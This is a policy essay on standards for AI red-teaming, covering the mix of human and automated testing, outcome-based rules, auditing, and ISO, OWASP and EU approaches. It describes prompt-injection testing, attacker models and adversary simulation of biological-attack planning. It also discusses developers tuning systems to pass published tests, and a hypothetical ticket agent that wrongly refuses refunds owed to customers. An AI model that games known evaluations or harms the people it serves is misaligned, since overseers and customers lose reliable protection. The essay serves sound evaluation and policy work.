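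Even companies experienced in red-teaming asked NIST for concrete guidance. Google complained that people often use "red-teaming" as a catch-all, which it called confusing and potentially counter-productive. The Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large US companies, wanted global standards and consistent definitions. Apollo Research, a start-up that evaluates AI models, argued that clear standards would help small businesses compete on more equal terms and spare companies the cost of refitting products later.

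The research literature supports Google's complaint. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 papers on red-teaming and related attacks. People did the work by hand in 20, and AI models helped in 42, typically by writing test cases or spotting bad answers. The other 42 either used algorithms to search for attacks or targeted a particular weak point, such as a step in the model's training. Two models that have both been "red-teamed" may therefore have had no test in common.

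Support for a shared vocabulary doesn't imply support for a prescribed mix. Google also asked NIST to keep its guidelines flexible and to require or recommend outside red-teamers only where necessary and technologically feasible, but it didn't explain how to judge feasibility. Intel suggested controlling the cost by starting with technical experts and professional red-teamers, then adding specialists from other fields as needed. Civil society groups wanted outsiders involved from the start. The commenters broadly agreed that NIST should define its terms, but they disagreed about who should do the more expensive work of testing.

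A minimum also needs a unit of measurement, and the obvious ones work badly. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, 50 outside experts spent between 10 and 40 hours each testing it, or 500 to 2,000 hours in total. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, about 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to attack models from several developers, or about 1,800 hours in total if they all used their full time. A rule that counted hours would treat the two exercises as roughly equal, although a biologist with a week to think and an attendee with 50 minutes will probably find different things.

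### Setting outcomes instead

In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advised NIST to focus its evaluation guidelines on desired outcomes rather than specific technical methods. They warned that rigid methods "may quickly become obsolete". Under their approach, a standard for dangerous capabilities would name the capability, such as helping someone obtain a biological weapon, and let evaluators decide how best to test for it.

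They were right about that. Their own comment describes four types of red-teaming: testing by a developer's staff, testing by outside experts, large public contests, and simulations of a determined adversary. They said the list was incomplete and mentioned automated testing only in a footnote. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Red was outperforming people at prompt injection. A mix based on common practice in early 2024 would therefore have included too little automated testing, and one based on the 2025 finding that a crowd of people outperformed an automated search would have been out of date after about a year.

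Prescribing outcomes is difficult because someone has to measure them. A laboratory can test whether a fire door lasts 30 minutes by putting it in a furnace, but a test of whether the museum's chatbot can withstand a determined child for ten minutes depends on the child's skill. A standard would have to specify the attacker's skill, tools and budget, which means prescribing much of the method. NIST's ART system could supply a figure for such a standard, but the figure would apply only to attackers that work like ART.

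Ee and colleagues also wanted NIST's guidelines to include a method called "adversary simulation", in which experts pursue a malicious goal over weeks or months, with the skill and persistence of a real attacker. They cite an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which 14 groups of three researchers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and the internet, others with only the internet. The internet-only groups served as a control, showing how much of the danger existed without the model. Ee and colleagues recommend such control groups. Because adversary simulation is expensive, they would reserve it for potentially catastrophic risks.

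This advice is compatible with their preference for outcomes. They offered adversary simulation as an example of good practice, and it specifies how realistic the attack should be but not which tools to use. If real attackers start to use attacker models, a realistic simulation has to include them, so the mix changes without a rewrite of the standard.

The approach suits large developers better than small organisations. OpenAI can decide for itself how to simulate a capable adversary, but the museum's head of ticketing probably can't, and might reasonably prefer to be told how many testers to hire and for how long.

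### Treating it as software testing

CISA, one of the agencies behind the October 2026 Key Practices, had earlier held that AI red-teaming needs no separate system. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the agency, Spring and Bawa place it within testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), a family of checks that engineers have used for more than four decades to make software safer and more secure.

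Spring and Bawa reject the idea that AI is too unusual for these checks. Ordinary software can also kill people. In the 1980s, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. One cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are unpredictable and hard to reproduce, much like a chatbot's occasional bad answer. A tiny change in input can also drastically change how ordinary software behaves. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a byte or so of network data.

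This spares an organisation from running two testing processes side by side. The museum's supplier presumably tests its booking software already, so it could add the red team's findings to the same bug list and give them to the same engineers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC took a similar approach in TS 42119-2 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI and uses the risks to choose suitable tests.

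Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend pairing red-teaming with TEVV but concede that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to AI. One difference is in repairs. Engineers who find the cause of a race condition can remove it, but developers often respond to a model's harmful answers with more training, which Ee and colleagues note may only make those answers rarer. Ee and colleagues also contrast AI with the most safety-critical aviation software, where engineers must trace each safety requirement to the code that meets it and check that no code lacks a requirement. Nobody can do that reliably with the billions of parameters in a language model. An engineer who closes a bug report for an AI agent may therefore have made the failure less frequent without removing its cause.

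Spring and Bawa argue that testing AI and testing other software are alike in strategy and operation but differ in tactical detail. Their argument is useful for deciding which department should own red-teaming. But the choice between a human tester and an attacker model looks like a tactical detail, so that department would still have to decide the mix.

They define AI red-teaming as a third-party evaluation, which would exclude OpenAI's own use of GPT-Red, but the definition in NIST's draft on misuse would include it. The same test could therefore meet one agency's definition and not another's.

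### Is red-teaming being asked to do too much?

Feffer and colleagues argue that treating red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI safety verges on security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. None of the six industry exercises they studied led a developer to withhold a model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked. Red-teaming could then become a stamp of approval. A prescribed mix might make this worse, because a company could point to its 30 hours of human testing and 4,000 automated attempts regardless of the results.

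All six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what developers do now. Each also exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues want more top-down guidance, including requirements. Their criticism is best read as a case for guidelines that state what red-teaming is for and what must happen after it.

Majumdar and colleagues go further. They would start red-teaming before anyone builds anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. They think red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk to a search for flaws in finished models. If the museum had followed their approach, it might have asked whether an AI agent should issue refunds. If the clerks could handle them, the museum could have left out the refund tool, which would have prevented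 three of the four high-severity flaws in the specimen record.

An attacker model would not have produced this suggestion, because its instructions were to attack the agent the museum had already built. But Majumdar and colleagues believe that much of what now passes for red-teaming could be structured and automated with methods from cybersecurity. They would have software do most of the routine testing and people from several professions question the plan.

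The drawback is that an auditor can count attempts and read transcripts, but can't easily check whether a planning meeting involved critical thinking. Stretching "red-teaming" to cover every stage of a project would also add to the confusion that Google complained about. A standards body could instead require a design review, call it that, and keep "red-teaming" for attacks on a system.

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, ask who gets to define harm. Their report, for the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on interviews with 26 people and observation of three public red-teaming events. They found that organisers invite the public to test systems that already exist, which gives people little say over systems still in development.

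Suppose the ticket agent often misreads emails from customers who write in broken English, and refuses refunds that the museum owes them. The museum's threat model is about outsiders who try to cheat it, so its testers and its attacker model would both look for undeserved refunds, and both sets of results might present the agent's strictness as a strength. Changing the mix of people and software wouldn't help, because both work from the museum's definition of failure.

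A standards body can't write that definition for every organisation, but it could require organisers to consult the people a system affects before setting the goals. Consultation won't always produce agreement. Of the 104 papers Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition or seriousness people may dispute, such as hate speech. Only 19 dealt solely with risks that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information.

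Red-teaming cannot address some public concerns. Many of the individuals who wrote to NIST objected to the use of artists' work as training data without consent, or to malicious deepfakes. Even a perfect combination of automated and manual red-teaming would not resolve the objection about training data.

### Testing to the recipe

Developers can prepare for a published mix of automated and manual red-teaming just as they can for a published list of attack prompts. Apollo Research told NIST that red-teaming works only if the system's developers don't know the red team's methods, because otherwise they may build the system to pass, even without meaning to.

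Suppose both suppliers' agents start with 100 flaws each, 30 of which a published test can detect. The first supplier ignores the test and fixes 50 flaws as it finds them. Its agent still has 50 flaws, of which the test will detect about 15. The second supplier studies the test and fixes only the 30 flaws it detects. Its agent passes with no findings but still has 70 flaws, while the safer agent gets a bad report.

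Financial auditors handle this problem reasonably well by working to published standards without telling clients in advance which invoices they will check. A standards body could likewise publish the definition of success, minimum budgets and reporting rules for red-teaming, while each red team kept its attacker model and best ideas secret until the test was over. Results would be less comparable, since two red teams with different secret attacks may reach different results on the same system. A standards body has to accept some of that loss, because if developers knew the attacks in advance, the scores would be comparable but would measure preparation for the test.

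Secrecy also works better when the testers are independent of the developer, because a developer that runs the prescribed attacker model against its own product will almost certainly know the test method. Apollo Research pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticised the delegation of important safety checks to the manufacturer.

Prescribing a large automated share could also narrow the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. If a guideline required 80% of attempts to be automated, testers would probably concentrate on goals such as extracting a secret, where a program can recognise success. They would spend less time testing whether the agent misleads customers about their rights, which is much harder to score.

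### Who would rely on voluntary guidance?

NIST can't compel anyone to follow its guidance, but laws and contracts can give people reasons to use it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. Their evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The article doesn't specify how much of the testing should be manual. Singh and colleagues note that developers must also disclose their measures for adversarial testing.

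NIST's guidance has no official standing in Europe, but a US company with a procedure based on it would presumably want to use that procedure there, and the EU's rules don't rule that out. The International Network reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a fault in the test, it must hold in real conditions, and others must be able to reproduce it.

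These requirements set outcomes, but they still affect the mix. Reproducibility favours software, which is easier to run again than a human exercise. External validity depends on who the real attackers are. It would be hard to defend leaving out human testers if the attackers work by hand, or leaving out software if they have attacker models. A developer that has to meet both requirements will often need both methods.

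Auditors in the United States will also need a standard to audit against. Illinois has had an AI audit law since 2026, and in September 2026 leading AI companies promised to use outside auditors in a voluntary accord with the White House. Without an external standard, an auditor can check that a company followed its own procedure but will struggle to show that the procedure is inadequate. For example, a company whose procedure calls for one afternoon of human testing complies by doing only that much. Ee and colleagues wanted NIST to set minimum standards for the time, funding, computing power and other resources that outside evaluators get. Such a minimum would help an auditor more than a required ratio of manual to automated testing, because it would protect the depth of the test and leave open who carries it out.

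Buyers can use the guidance in contracts. Suppose the museum's contract requires its supplier to red-team the ticket agent "in line with NIST guidance". The "Human/AI" category in AI 600-1 is so broad that one employee with a chatbot could satisfy the clause, and the museum would have little ground for complaint. A better clause would name the threat model, the minimum effort from testers and from software, and the person who confirms the results. It might also require the supplier to hand over the full record. The *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, lists criteria for assessing firms that sell AI red-teaming services or tools.

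Like the October 2026 Key Practices, a prescribed mix could also matter in court. If NIST recommended a particular mix, a company that had followed it could cite that in its defence after an incident. This would encourage reluctant companies to do at least the recommended amount, but give careful companies a reason to stop there.

### What other bodies have specified

OWASP's guide to red-teaming generative AI (2025) comes closest to stating a mix. It describes threat modelling, scenario-based testing and automated tooling as central, "supported by human expertise to address nuanced issues". This suggests that software should do most of the attacking and people should handle the difficult cases. That division is a sensible default for broad, repetitive testing, but it fits less well with the failures in human approval that Microsoft's testers kept exploiting, which were serious and needed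 attention to the whole system from the start.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* instructs testers to conduct "manual or automated tests" for each attack scenario. Read literally, this lets them use only manual or only automated tests. OWASP has since released a red-teaming manual with an eight-phase method. The guide from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, covers automated tools and manual red-teaming in separate sections, both within the step in which testers carry out the attacks.

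The International Network, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union, left red-team testing out of its 2026 best-practice document, though it recognises that software can do some of this testing. Its advice on ordinary automated evaluations is still relevant. It considers them a complement to manual methods, particularly useful for screening alongside periodic human review. It also wants evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. That requirement would apply directly to the judge that scores an attacker model's attempts, and would give people a specific task without prescribing what share of the attacks they carry out.

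ISO and IEC registered a specification devoted to red-teaming, TS 42119-7, as a project in April 2025. Its planned scope covers terminology, choosing risks and objectives, methods for planning and carrying out a test, and reporting the findings. It doesn't mention a mix of manual and automated work. The specification is meant to apply to all types of AI system, from chatbots to software that reads medical scans, so a fixed ratio seems unlikely. In late August 2026, it was still an approved work item, well short of publication.

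A companion document, TS 42119-8, covers how to assess the quality of text-to-text generative AI systems. Singapore proposed it to standardise benchmarking and red-teaming, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. The ISO/IEC working group has prepared a draft, which is to include ways of analysing and interpreting results. Because it covers both benchmarking and red-teaming, it may be a better place than TS 42119-7 for advice on combining different kinds of test.

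The European Telecommunications Standards Institute also published a baseline security standard for AI, ETSI EN 304 223, in late 2025. HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard* (2026) says the standard strongly signals the importance of security testing, and that independent researchers and red teams play a critical part in that testing. HackerOne sells access to such researchers, so it has an interest in that reading.

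Apollo Research urged NIST in 2024 to prioritize aligning domestic and international standards for evaluating the most capable models. That advice is more pressing now that ISO and IEC have a red-teaming specification under way and NIST appears to have none. If ISO and IEC finish first, companies that sell in several countries will probably build their procedures around the international text, and NIST would find it harder to ask for a different division of work between people and software.
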